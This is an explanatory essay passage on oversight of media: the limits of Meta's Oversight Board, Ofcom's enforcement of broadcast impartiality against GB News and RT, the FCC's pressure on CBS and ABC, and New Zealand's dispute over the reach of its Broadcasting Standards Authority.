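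On this account, the Board has good reason to criticize Meta's procedures rather than settle questions of substance. Douek finds this pattern well beyond the Trump case. In July 2022, Meta asked whether its rules on COVID-19 misinformation were still appropriate. Nine months later, the Board told Meta to keep the rules for now and reassess each of the 80 false claims it was removing, which was close to the question Meta had asked. The Board also declined to recommend a rule on nudity, and instead told Meta to study the effects on human rights and then define its own criteria.

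Meta can also avoid difficult advice by withdrawing its request for it. In 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on posts about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, against the Board's wishes. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* discussed the danger to employees as the reason, but noted that Russia had been threatening platform staff long before Meta made the request.

The Board's harsher language in 2026 is only weak evidence against Douek's argument, because she expects the Board to rebuke Meta in public. Rebukes improve its reputation and do the company little harm. A better test would be a ruling or recommendation that seriously hurt Meta's business or its relations with the US government. The Board has not yet prevailed in a dispute of that kind, but the cross-check reforms and the notices about government requests show that it can obtain more than symbolic concessions.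 Douek rejects the view that the Board is a sham and considers it meaningfully independent.

David Wong and Luciano Floridi had reached a similarly mixed view in *Meta's Oversight Board* (2022), a review of the early literature. They credited the Board with making moderation more transparent, winning reforms through its recommendations and being willing to overrule Meta. They thought its main weaknesses included a narrow remit, limited impact and Meta's control over whether the Board's rulings set a precedent. The events of 2025 fit the last point especially well, since Meta could change the rules that earlier rulings had interpreted.

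Critics also say that Meta created the Board to shield itself from regulation. Kate Klonick, who followed the Board's creation closely, told Platformer that Zuckerberg once believed creating it was in his interest and the right thing to do. She added that technology companies felt more vulnerable to US regulators at the time. Zuckerberg has also presented the Board to lawmakers as an example for regulation. If he hoped to prevent new laws, he failed in Europe, where the Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give reasons for removals and to offer appeals. It is harder to tell whether the Board weakened the case for US legislation, because Congress might have done nothing anyway.

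Klonick reluctantly gave the Board a C. She blamed its funding for some of its caution, since members may not want to lose "a very nice paycheck". But she would still have created it, and she valued that it lets civil society groups raise concerns with Meta publicly, when previously they had to know someone at the company.

The Board's main defence is that critics count the wrong things. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Five Years of the Oversight Board, from Experiment to Essential Institution*, a podcast episode that the Board sponsored, Carozza argued that the Board chooses a few cases to fix problems affecting everyone. He said that Meta accepted fewer recommendations in the early years, before members understood what was technically and economically possible. The increase since then may reflect growing expertise, but it could also mean that the Board has learned to ask for less.

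Carozza accepted that the Board is expensive, but put its cost at under a hundredth of a percent of Meta's annual turnover. Meta reportedly pledged $30 million or more a year, which is closer to two hundredths of a percent of its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, but still a tiny share. That comes to more than $460,000 for each of 65 decisions. This would be far too much to pay for an appeals service, but it could be good value if the Board's recommendations improve how Meta treats billions of users.

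Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights doubts that the present design can do this. He told Dawn that a body overseeing so many users would need to be much larger and faster, and have the power to change Meta's systems. The Board concedes in the five-year report that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. It had hoped that other social media companies would accept similar oversight, perhaps from the Board itself, but none had by December 2025.

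## How does Ofcom enforce impartiality on private broadcasters?

A private television channel must obey the rules of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to keep its licence, so it can't opt out of the rules without going off the air. The Oversight Board has no such power over social media companies. Ofcom requires television channels to treat politics with "due impartiality", while British newspapers may campaign for a political party.

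Ofcom also has to satisfy the courts. It has fought two major cases against GB News, the channel that gave Jacob Rees-Mogg his programme. Ofcom lost the first in February 2025, when a judge rejected its interpretation of its own rules, and won the second in December 2026. Some critics say Ofcom lets GB News do as it likes, while others say it persecutes the channel.

### The law and the Code

Section 319 of the Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to write a code of standards for television and radio that aims, among other things, to ensure that broadcasters present news with due impartiality. Section 320 adds requirements for matters of political or industrial controversy and current public policy. A company that owns a channel may not use its programmes to express the company's opinions on these subjects, and television channels must preserve due impartiality on them in all their programmes.

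Parliament therefore set the principle and left Ofcom to write the detailed rules, which are in Section Five of the Broadcasting Code. Five of those rules matter most here.

| Rule | Subject | What the broadcaster must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | News in any form | Report it with due accuracy and present it with due impartiality |
| 5.3 | News programmes | Not use a politician as a newsreader, interviewer or reporter, unless there is an exceptional editorial reason |
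| 5.5 | Political or industrial controversy and current public policy | Preserve due impartiality, either within a programme or across a series |
| 5.11 | Major matters of the same kinds | Preserve due impartiality in each programme, or in clearly linked and timely programmes |
| 5.12 | The same major matters | Include an appropriately wide range of significant views, give them due weight, and not misrepresent views or facts |

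The Code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters do not have to give each side equal time or include every argument. Ofcom considers the type of programme and channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach.

This allows opinionated television. The host of a discussion programme, unlike a newsreader in a bulletin, can argue for lower immigration, as long as the programme or series also adequately represents other views.

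Whether a programme has adequately represented opposing views is a normative judgement. Suppose a host attacks a carbon tax for ten minutes and then reads out two messages from viewers who support it. Some people would consider that a fair hearing and others a token gesture, and Ofcom's Code has no formula for deciding which it is.

The rules on major matters are stricter mainly about when a channel must broadcast other views. A channel could balance a one-sided item on parking charges in a later episode of the same series. If the item were about the government's record before a general election, the channel would have to include other views in the same programme or in a clearly linked one shown soon enough. Ofcom decides which matters are major, and a narrower definition gives channels more freedom to leave opposing views to another episode.

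### From a complaint to the loss of a licence

A case normally goes through five stages:

1. **Complaint.** Any viewer can complain, usually within 20 working days of the broadcast. Ofcom can also start a case without a complaint.
2. **Assessment.** Ofcom's staff decide whether the programme raises a potentially substantive issue under the Code. Most complaints end here.
3. **Investigation.** Ofcom asks the broadcaster for its comments, sends it a preliminary view and considers the reply.
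4. **Decision.** Ofcom decides whether the programme broke the Code and publishes its reasons.
5. **Sanction.** For a serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless breach, Ofcom can begin a separate process to choose a penalty, and the broadcaster can argue its case again.

Ofcom can tell a channel not to repeat the material, order an on-air correction, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence, according to Prolific North's *GB News to challenge Ofcom Rishi Sunak ‘People’s Forum’ impartiality ruling*. The maximum fine for a commercial television channel is £250,000 or 5% of its qualifying revenue, whichever is greater. Most breaches lead to no penalty beyond the published decision.

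Ofcom writes the Code, investigates breaches and chooses the penalty. The main outside check is judicial review, in which the High Court decides whether Ofcom acted lawfully, not whether the court would have made the same decision. If Ofcom loses, the court usually sends the matter back for Ofcom to decide again. Both broadcasters and complainants can seek judicial review. Neither Meta nor its users can challenge an Oversight Board ruling in this way.

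### Who appoints Ofcom's board and who pays

A government minister appoints the chair and the other non-executive members of Ofcom's board. The non-executives choose the chief executive, with the minister's approval. The minister can remove a non-executive only on limited grounds, such as misconduct or a conflict of interest, and has no role in decisions about individual programmes. Ofcom also has a Content Board, a committee of the main board.

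The weak point is that ministers choose Ofcom's chair. In 2021 an interview panel judged their reported favourite, Paul Dacre, a former editor of the Daily Mail, unsuitable for the post. But the panel could not stop ministers from rerunning the competition and letting Dacre reapply. He withdrew that November, and the government eventually chose Michael Grade, a Conservative peer and former BBC chairman.

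Broadcasters pay for their own regulation through licence fees. Industry funding is less of a problem here than for the Oversight Board, because a channel that dislikes a ruling cannot withhold its fee and stay on air. Fines go to the Treasury, so Ofcom gains nothing by imposing them. The government has some financial influence, since it limits what Ofcom can spend.

### RT: a fine, two appeals to the courts and a revoked licence

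Ofcom found that RT, a channel funded by the Russian state, had broken the impartiality rules in seven programmes broadcast in March and April 2018. Most of them were about the war in Syria or the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. In July 2019 Ofcom fined RT £200,000.

RT challenged the decisions in court, arguing among other things that Ofcom should have taken account of the "dominant media narrative" because British viewers could easily find the opposite view on other channels. The High Court rejected the challenge in 2020, and the Court of Appeal rejected it in 2021. The duty of impartiality applies to each broadcaster's own service, so a channel cannot excuse a one-sided programme by pointing to its competitors.

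Under the present law, a channel must provide balance itself, a rule that matters for more channels than RT. Some people defend GB News as a counterweight to the BBC and other established broadcasters. That may be a good argument for changing the law, but it does not satisfy the current rule.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ofcom opened 29 investigations into RT's coverage. It revoked RT's licence on 18 March, before completing the investigations, because it no longer considered the licence holder "fit and proper" to broadcast. It cited the company's ties to the Russian state and new Russian laws that made independent reporting on the war a crime. Ofcom thought these laws made it impossible for RT to follow the impartiality rules.

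By then RT had already disappeared from British screens because EU sanctions had cut off its distribution. The culture secretary had also written to Ofcom about the channel in February. The letter does not prove that Ofcom acted under political pressure, since Ofcom had been ruling against RT for years and had a substantial reason of its own. But the case is poor evidence of how Ofcom would treat a domestic channel with powerful supporters, because hardly anyone in British politics was defending RT.

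### February 2025: Ofcom loses on the meaning of its rules

GB News has political allies, and several of them have presented its programmes. In March 2024 Ofcom found that five programmes from May and June 2023 had broken Rules 5.1 and 5.3 because politicians had acted as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters. Ofcom imposed no fine, but its *GB News Decisions Five Broadcast Standards Decisions* (2024) put the channel "on notice" that repeated breaches could lead to a sanction.

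GB News challenged two of the decisions in court. Both concerned *State of the Nation*, the programme Rees-Mogg presented while he was a Conservative MP. In May 2023 he read out breaking news that a civil jury had found against Donald Trump in a case brought by the writer E. Jean Carroll. In June he updated viewers on fatal stabbings in Nottingham and spoke to a GB News reporter. Both segments were part of a longer discussion programme.

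Ofcom first treated these segments as news, even though the rest of the programme was discussion, and applied the rule against politicians acting as newsreaders. It then treated the presence of a politician as enough to make the news partial, whatever he said.

Mrs Justice Collins Rice rejected both steps in the High Court's *GB News -v- Ofcom* (2025). CMS's *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News’ judicial review* gives a detailed account of her reasoning:

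- **Rule 5.3** covers news programmes. *State of the Nation* was a current affairs programme, and in the judge's view no programme can belong to both categories at once. The rule therefore did not apply to any part of it.
- **Rule 5.1** does apply to news within a current affairs programme. But Ofcom has to examine the facts of each case, and may not presume that a politician who reads the news is partial.
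- **Freedom of expression.** Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on speech must be "prescribed by law", which means that people can reasonably foresee how it will apply. Ofcom's interpretation was new and did not appear in its own guidance, so it failed this test.

GB News also complained that Ofcom had widened its investigation without notice. The judge did not rule conclusively on this because she thought the real dispute was about what the rules meant.

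The third point resembles the legality test that the Oversight Board applies to Meta's rules, except that the court's view of the rule was binding. According to CMS, this was Ofcom's first loss in a case of this kind.

The judgment protects broadcasters from a regulator that stretches its rules after the event, which is a real danger when the same body writes and applies them. It also has the awkward result that a politician who may not read a one-minute bulletin in a news programme may read the same words in a discussion programme an hour later. A viewer who has just switched on might not notice the difference. Rule 5.1 still applies to the second bulletin, but Ofcom now has to find partiality in what the politician says or how the programme presents it.

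Ofcom accepted the ruling and in March 2025 withdrew the other three decisions, which rested on the same interpretation. They concerned a programme presented by Esther McVey and Philip Davies, both Conservative MPs at the time. GB News's chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, complained that Ofcom corrected the channel's record only after its lawyers asked why the website did not reflect the judgment (RadioToday's *Ofcom removes three more breaches for GB News following court ruling*).

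Ofcom also dropped its remaining investigations into politicians as presenters. Ofcom's *Note to Broadcasters* (2025) listed six programmes: one on GB News, three on Talk or Talk TV, one on Local TV, and an LBC radio programme with David Lammy, a senior Labour politician. The judgment therefore also benefited channels other than GB News and politicians outside the Conservative Party.

### Ofcom proposes a stricter rule, then drops it

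A regulator that loses an argument about the wording of its code can try to change the wording. Ofcom's *Politicians presenting news* (2025), a consultation that opened in May, proposed extending Rule 5.3 to news in every type of programme. The change would still have let politicians host discussions, but would normally have barred them from reading the news, reporting it or conducting news interviews during those discussions.

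CMS found the reason for this unclear. If a politician may host an hour of political argument, it is hard to see why she should not give a short factual update, which is probably the least partisan part of the programme. A host may also struggle to tell where an update ends and debate about it begins. Supporters of the change could answer that viewers trust news more than opinion, so a politician gains credibility by delivering the news.

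Ofcom called the responses to its consultation on politicians acting as presenters "polarised", according to Wiggin's *Politicians presenting the news*. Broadcasters warned that the proposed rule change would be a "de facto ban" on politicians presenting any type of programme (Tobitt, 2025, *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters*). Other respondents wanted Ofcom to stop politicians from presenting current affairs as well, but Ofcom replied that this was outside the scope of the consultation.

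In October 2025 Ofcom left the rule as it was and issued new guidance, which explains how Rules 5.1 and 5.3 fit together and updates the definition of a politician. Politicians can still present programmes as long as they are not standing in a current or imminent election and the programme otherwise follows the Code.

Cristina Nicolotti Squires, Ofcom's group director for broadcasting, defended the result as a way to protect audiences while "safeguarding freedom of expression" and leaving broadcasters free to choose their presenters (RadioToday's *Ofcom updates guidance on politicians presenting news*). The argument is serious because voters may learn more from a politician's programme than from a two-minute interview. But free expression does not settle the question alone, since Ofcom has kept its existing rule restricting who can present a news programme.

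The government's culture department did not respond to the consultation, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Broadcasting* (2026). By October 2026, however, ministers were "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters, according to Mortimer's *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (2026). Parliament can change the law if it disagrees with Ofcom's decision.

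### December 2026: Ofcom wins on the Sunak programme

The second GB News case concerned *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, an hour-long programme broadcast live on 12 February 2024. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, answered questions from a studio audience, with a general election expected within the year. Ofcom received 547 complaints and opened an investigation three days after the broadcast, according to The Anglo-Celt's *GB News loses High Court bid to block Ofcom sanction*.

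In May 2024 Ofcom found that the programme had broken Rules 5.11 and 5.12 by giving Sunak "a mostly uncontested platform" to promote his government's policies and performance (Ofcom, 2024). It accepted that some of the audience's questions were critical of the government, but audience members could not challenge Sunak's answers and the presenter did little to challenge them. Sunak also criticised Labour, and nobody presented Labour's side.

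GB News could have satisfied the rules with other programmes, if they had been timely and clearly linked to this one. The channel said it had planned a similar programme with Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, but it had not announced one when Sunak appeared.

In October 2024 Ofcom fined GB News £100,000 and ordered it to broadcast a statement of the findings. Ofcom's *Decision* gave the seriousness and "repeated nature" of the breach as reasons. Ofcom had found a breach of the same two rules in 2023, after McVey and Davies interviewed Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor and a fellow Conservative. The 2025 judgment concerned different rules, so it did not affect that finding.

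GB News asked for judicial review of both the breach decision and the fine. Its two main arguments were that Sunak's appearance was meant to begin a series with different party leaders, and that Ofcom had caused the imbalance itself, because Labour put its participation on hold after Ofcom announced the investigation. The magazine spiked supported the channel and described the audience as "sceptical" voters who had grilled the prime minister.

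The High Court ruled against GB News in *GB News -v- OFCOM* (2026) on 4 December. Mrs Justice Collins Rice, who had ruled for the broadcaster in 2025, held that it should have made other arrangements when the Labour programme fell through. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) quotes her as saying, "There was no plan B," and, "In the result, there was a failure to maintain a duly impartial outcome."

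Because the rules concern the outcome, a broadcaster does not satisfy them by intending to be balanced or by inviting a rival party that declines. Labour could not have put GB News in breach simply by staying away, though, because the channel had other ways to comply. It could have shown a linked programme with critics from other parties, or told the presenter to question Sunak's answers and put the opposition's case to him.

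According to the court's press summary, quoted in The London Economic's *Cough up! High Court tells GB News to pay £100,000 fine* (2026), Ofcom had properly considered all the facts, including the coming election, the prominent platform the programme had given Sunak, and the lack of sufficient alternative views in that programme or a later one. The court also refused permission to challenge the fine, so that part of the case never reached a full hearing.

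The two judgments are consistent because the court was strict about what the rules mean but gave Ofcom more freedom to judge whether a particular programme was balanced enough. In the 2025 case, Ofcom had read a rule in a way its words did not support and had relied on a presumption instead of examining the facts. In the 2026 case, the rules were reasonably clear, and Ofcom applied them to the facts of one programme.

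GB News had not appealed by 5 December 2026 but said it was considering doing so. In a statement reproduced in *A fine old mess* (Stanley, 2026), Frangopoulos maintained that Ofcom's investigation was premature and had "undermined well-advanced arrangements" with Labour. He welcomed the fact that Ofcom and the court had accepted that the format could comply with the Code, and promised it would return in 2027.

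The case also shows how slowly a statutory penalty can take effect. Ofcom published its breach finding before the July 2024 election, so voters could read it. But Ofcom agreed not to enforce the sanction until the court proceedings had ended, and the judgment came almost 34 months after the broadcast. Viewers who saw Sunak's programme had still not seen the statement of findings that GB News was supposed to broadcast. Stanley argues that the legal process delays effective regulation. The delay arises partly because broadcasters can challenge a regulator's decisions in court, and the 2025 case is a good reason to let them do so.

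### Does Ofcom enforce the rules too little or too much?

Ofcom's critics disagree about whether it is too strict or too lenient. *Ofcom’s vendetta against GB News has got to stop* (spiked, 2025) called the regulator "a serious threat to broadcasters' freedom of speech". On this view, a public body should not decide whether political television is balanced, and the threat of investigation makes channels cautious even when they have done nothing wrong. The five decisions that Ofcom lost or withdrew support part of this complaint, because they left GB News with a record of breaches for a year that it should never have had.

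Others think Ofcom does far too little. Mortimer reported that a former Ofcom standards chief accused the regulator of taking a "two tier" approach to GB News.

The 2025 judgment depended on the distinction between news and current affairs, which may also leave a gap in the rules. If discussion programmes mostly cover the day's news, the stricter rules for news programmes apply to less of what viewers would regard as news. But subject matter alone cannot determine whether a programme is news, because current affairs programmes have always discussed the news, and a debate about a budget is different from a report of its contents.

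In *Screen scandal*, Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, objects to Nigel Farage leading the party Reform UK while presenting a programme on GB News. Rusbridger reports that Farage declared £585,000 in fees from the channel between becoming an MP in July 2024 and December 2025, nearly six times the fine for the Sunak programme. He also quotes an unnamed journalist who thought that a GB News interview with Donald Trump in November 2025 "could not possibly comply" with the Code, because the presenter left false or contentious statements unchallenged.

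Farage's fees suggest that a £100,000 fine would matter little to the channel if it considered a format valuable. They do not prove that his programmes are partial, and under the 2025 judgment Ofcom cannot assume this. Ofcom also has the stronger threat of revoking a licence, but using it against a domestic news channel over a few unbalanced programmes would be extraordinary. It could instead impose larger fines for repeated breaches.

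Ofcom's most important decisions may be those to dismiss complaints without investigating them. The Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings legal cases, complained about eleven TalkTV programmes in which hosts and guests discussed transgender issues. In March 2026 Ofcom dismissed ten of the complaints at the assessment stage, and the group went to court over nine of them. In its *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026), the group argues that Ofcom made serious errors of law in dismissing them.

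Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a judge allowed the case to proceed on three of its four grounds. Those three grounds concern harmful or offensive material, the misrepresentation of views and facts, and due impartiality. Permission means only that the arguments deserve a hearing. Even if the group wins, the court would probably order Ofcom to reconsider the complaints, and Ofcom could still conclude that the programmes complied with the Code.

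## What happens to broadcasting oversight when politics or technology changes?

Ofcom can enforce impartiality because ministers stay out of individual programmes and political television channels still need a licence, but neither condition is guaranteed. In November 2026 a judge found that the US broadcasting regulator had probably retaliated against a network for its political content. New Zealand's government plans to abolish a regulator whose remit covers less and less of what people watch and hear.

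### The Fairness Doctrine and scarce frequencies

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, adopted the Fairness Doctrine in 1949. The doctrine required stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views on those issues a reasonable opportunity to be heard. Without the first requirement, a station could have met the second by avoiding controversial issues.

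The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A small Pennsylvania station had broadcast a preacher's attack on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the FCC ordered the station to provide it. The Court reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to choose among them. Those it chose had no constitutional right to keep everyone else off the air, and the rights of viewers and listeners took priority over theirs.

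In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, which don't need a radio frequency to publish. The government's power over broadcast content therefore depended on broadcasters' technical need for frequencies.

The doctrine was also open to partisan use. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that Democrats had organised demands for reply time against right-wing stations in the 1960s, and that Cook had worked with them. A former Kennedy administration official told Friendly that they had hoped to make right-wing programmes too expensive to continue. Even a valid demand could serve this purpose, because the station had to pay lawyers or give up airtime to deal with it.

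The FCC stopped enforcing the fairness doctrine in August 1987. Its main reasons were that cable and new stations had made outlets much less scarce, and that the doctrine discouraged the controversial programmes it was supposed to encourage, because a station that avoided an issue attracted fewer complaints. Congress had tried to write the doctrine into law that June, but President Reagan vetoed the bill.

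The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested the second reason in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997). If the doctrine had discouraged controversy, stations should have broadcast more news and talk once it ended. They compared the formats of US radio stations before and after repeal, from 1975 to 1995. The share of AM stations with news, talk or similar formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. They concluded that the doctrine had suppressed such programming.

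The timing supports them, but the doctrine ended everywhere at once, so they had no stations still under it for comparison. AM stations were also losing music listeners to FM, which sounded better, and satellites let a single host reach hundreds of stations cheaply. Rush Limbaugh, the conservative host who became talk radio's biggest star, went national in 1988. Counting formats also measures the amount of talk rather than the range of opinion, so a town that gained three conservative talk stations and no liberal ones would count as a success.

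### How the FCC used its remaining powers

The FCC kept its power to renew licences and to approve their transfer when companies merge. In both cases it must decide whether the result serves "the public interest", which the law does not define. It also kept its policy against news distortion, which lets it act if a broadcaster deliberately falsifies the news. The FCC has traditionally required strong evidence, such as an instruction from management, and has very rarely found a violation.

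In October 2024 Donald Trump sued CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the presidential election. In January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, the FCC dismissed a news distortion complaint about the same interview. Trump then made Brendan Carr chair of the FCC, and Carr revived the complaint within days.

CBS's owner, Paramount, meanwhile needed the FCC's approval for its merger with Skydance, a film company. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit, which it described as unrelated to the merger, and the FCC approved the deal about three weeks later. Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to receive complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The FCC made these promises conditions of its approval without first ruling that CBS had distorted anything.

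Former FCC officials from both parties asked the agency to drop its news distortion policy, but Carr refused. Techdirt's *Former FCC Officials Push To Kill Dated ‘News Distortion’ Rule* (2025) supported the officials' campaign.

A regulator's threat can work without a formal proceeding. In September 2025 the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Two large owners of local stations, Nexstar and Sinclair, said they would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it for several days. The FCC had made no ruling that ABC could appeal.

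At the time, Nexstar was seeking the FCC's approval to buy a rival, TEGNA, so it had an obvious reason to avoid offending Carr, the FCC's chair. There is no proof that it dropped Kimmel to please him, and its managers may simply have disliked the remarks. The FCC later approved the purchase, but a federal court halted it in April 2026. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, welcomed the court's order and criticised a "same-day clearance, approval, and closing" in the FCC's *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (2026).

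Carr may soon have more room to bargain. *FCC Will Vote on Ownership Rules in December* (McLane, 2026) reports that the commission planned to vote on a proposal that would let it approve deals exceeding its limits on local ownership. When a regulator can grant exceptions to a limit instead of applying it equally to every company, each applicant has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

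### Equal time and *The View*

Congress also requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate to offer comparable time to rivals who ask for it. This equal opportunities rule, often called equal time, has exempted genuine news programmes, including news interviews, since 1959.

The FCC at first applied the interview exemption narrowly, to traditional news programmes, and began to widen it in 1984 with Phil Donahue's talk show, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which gives journalists legal support. The FCC exempted *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, in 2002, and the interviews on Jay Leno's late-night show in 2006.

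In January 2026, the FCC (2026) issued guidance warning television stations not to assume that the Leno decision covered similar shows. It said it had seen no evidence that any current talk show would qualify, and that a programme with partisan motives would not qualify. The guidance did not formally withdraw any exemption, but it tied each one to the programme "as it existed at the time of the request", so someone could argue that an old ruling does not cover a show that has since changed.

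The FCC opened an investigation into *The View* in February, after James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appeared on the show. ABC asked for a ruling that the show was still exempt. By July the public had submitted more than 77,000 comments, most of which supported the show, by ABC's count, according to Noveck (2026), in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*.

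There is a reasonable case for the guidance, since Congress made equal time a legal requirement and a popular host who interviewed only one party's candidates would give them a real advantage. The decision to single out television is harder to defend. Equal time also applies to radio, but the guidance didn't address it, and ABC complained that the FCC was ignoring conservative talk radio (Shepardson (2026), in *ABC says US TV regulator pushing Trump politics by targeting ‘The View’*).

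The investigation changed *The View*'s programming before the FCC had ruled on the exemption. The show cut its bookings of candidates starting in February, according to *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026), and hosted none in the months before the November elections. As a result, voters saw fewer interviews with candidates, although the rule was meant to give candidates fair access to voters.

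### The early review of ABC's licences

On 27 April 2026 Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke about him and the first lady. The next day the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply within a month to renew their licences, citing possible "unlawful discrimination" (Bloomberg's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026)). Carr said the concern was racial discrimination through the DEI policies of Disney, which owns ABC.

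The licences had 2.5 to 5.2 years left to run, according to the lawsuit ABC filed that August (ABC, 2026). The FCC had not used its early review power in more than fifty years, and had never used it on all of a network's own stations at once. After the review began, a coalition of conservative groups asked the agency to refuse the renewals because of the network's alleged bias, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

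The FCC told the court that an injunction "would only hobble" its investigation of serious allegations (MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*). It also argued that the case was premature because the agency had not refused to renew any licence.

Judge Loren AliKhan rejected both arguments on 25 November and blocked the review, calling it "not a close case". In her view the review itself was the injury, because a broadcaster "of ordinary firmness" would be frightened by the possible loss of its licences, as Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) quotes her. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". She noted that Disney had answered every question in the FCC's inquiry into its diversity practices,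 according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026).

The injunction is preliminary, so AliKhan thought ABC likely to win but has not issued a final judgment. Carr said the FCC would appeal (Butts (2026), in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). The case was unusually easy to prove because Trump and Carr made their threats in public. A more discreet chair could have ordered the same review and left a judge with little evidence of the motive.

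In December 2024 Disney, ABC's owner, agreed to pay $16 million, including legal fees, to settle Trump's lawsuit against ABC News, although many outside lawyers thought the company could have won. In 2026, under a new chief executive and with its licences at risk, the company went to court instead.

### Public interest or partisan pressure?

Carr defends his approach as a bargain. In an interview reported by Noveck (2026) in *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, he said broadcasters get free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars: "In exchange, you have to operate in the public ..." He wants to restore that obligation because Americans do not trust their news media. His argument has legal support because the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*. Britain also requires more of its broadcasters than Carr does.

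But Ofcom has to point to a published rule and explain how a programme broke it, whereas an FCC chair who relies on "the public interest" can decide what it means after seeing the programme. Seth Stern of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a campaign group, told Reason that even officials acting in good faith cannot judge journalism without letting politics affect them. His objection would rule out Ofcom too, and Ofcom's record suggests he goes too far. The narrower objection, that the FCC singled out the president's critics, is much stronger.

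This is capture by government. The FCC has some formal protection from it, because commissioners serve five-year terms and no more than three of the five may belong to the president's party. But the president chooses the chair, and Carr told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the FCC was not an independent agency. A chair who shares the president's aims can use the agency's power over content to serve them without any change in the law. The courts can stop him, as AliKhan did, but her order came seven months after the review began and three weeks after the elections.

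### New Zealand: is a livestream a broadcast?

New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA) rules on complaints about radio and television under a 1989 act. In July 2025 Sean Plunket, founder of the online outlet The Platform, described tikanga, Māori custom, as "mumbo jumbo" on his live talk show. A listener complained to The Platform that this was racist. The Platform replied that it was not a broadcaster, so the listener took the complaint to the BSA.

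The listener had no other body to complain to. The Otago Daily Times' *Just what is broadcasting?* pointed out that the New Zealand Media Council, the country's press council, can consider complaints only about its members, and that The Platform is not one of them.

The act defines broadcasting as the transmission of programmes to the public "by radio waves or other means of telecommunication", for reception on broadcasting receiving apparatus. It excludes programmes sent only to the person who requested them. The BSA reasoned that the internet is a means of telecommunication and that a scheduled livestream goes out to everyone at once. It also relied on the act's purpose of maintaining standards while technology changed quickly. The BSA provisionally claimed jurisdiction in October 2025, and Plunket called for the government to disband it (RNZ's *Sean Plunket calls for Broadcasting Standards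 Authority to be disbanded* (2025)). After taking legal advice, the BSA confirmed its claim on 31 March 2026.

In *Broadcasting Standards Authority's Jurisdiction Grab*, the legal blogger djhdcj argued that the BSA's own conduct undermined this reading of the law. For two decades the BSA had neither collected levies from online outlets nor written a code for them, which would be odd if the law had always covered them. In djhdcj's view, a body that wants to restrict speech in a new area should ask the High Court for a declaration or leave the gap to Parliament. A similar objection defeated Ofcom in 2025, when a judge found that broadcasters could not have foreseen how it would interpret its own rules.

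Steven Price, who writes about media law, expected the High Court to uphold the BSA. The words "other means of telecommunication" support the BSA's case, and Parliament presumably included them so that the act would cover more than radio waves. But the lack of an online code is a fairness problem, even if the BSA was right about its jurisdiction.

The BSA then upheld the complaint, along with another from the same person about an October programme that had discussed the case. But its victory did little to widen its jurisdiction. According to the BSA's *Jurisdiction FAQs*, the ruling does not extend to on-demand services such as Netflix and YouTube or to individuals who livestream. The act probably covers Plunket's live broadcasts but not recordings of them that someone plays the next day.

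### Abolition instead of a wider remit

On 22 September 2026 the government introduced a bill to abolish the BSA. The media minister, Paul Goldsmith, said people now switch freely between traditional channels and the internet, while the BSA can oversee only a small part of what they watch and hear (New Zealand Government's *Legislation to disestablish BSA introduced* (2026)). He expects the Media Council to become the main regulator of journalism. The BSA will continue until Parliament passes the bill.

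Goldsmith is right about the problem. When a law defines a regulator's remit by delivery technology, the regulator loses reach as audiences move, even if it keeps all its powers. The broadcasters still under its rules can then fairly complain that their online competitors escape them. Parliament could have ended that unfairness by extending the rules to those competitors, but the government chose to remove the rules for everyone and rely on self-regulation, which an outlet like The Platform can decline to join. *Government officials think scrapping the BSA is a really bad idea* (Neville, 2026) reports that officials had warned Goldsmith of "significant potential risks" in abolishing the BSA.

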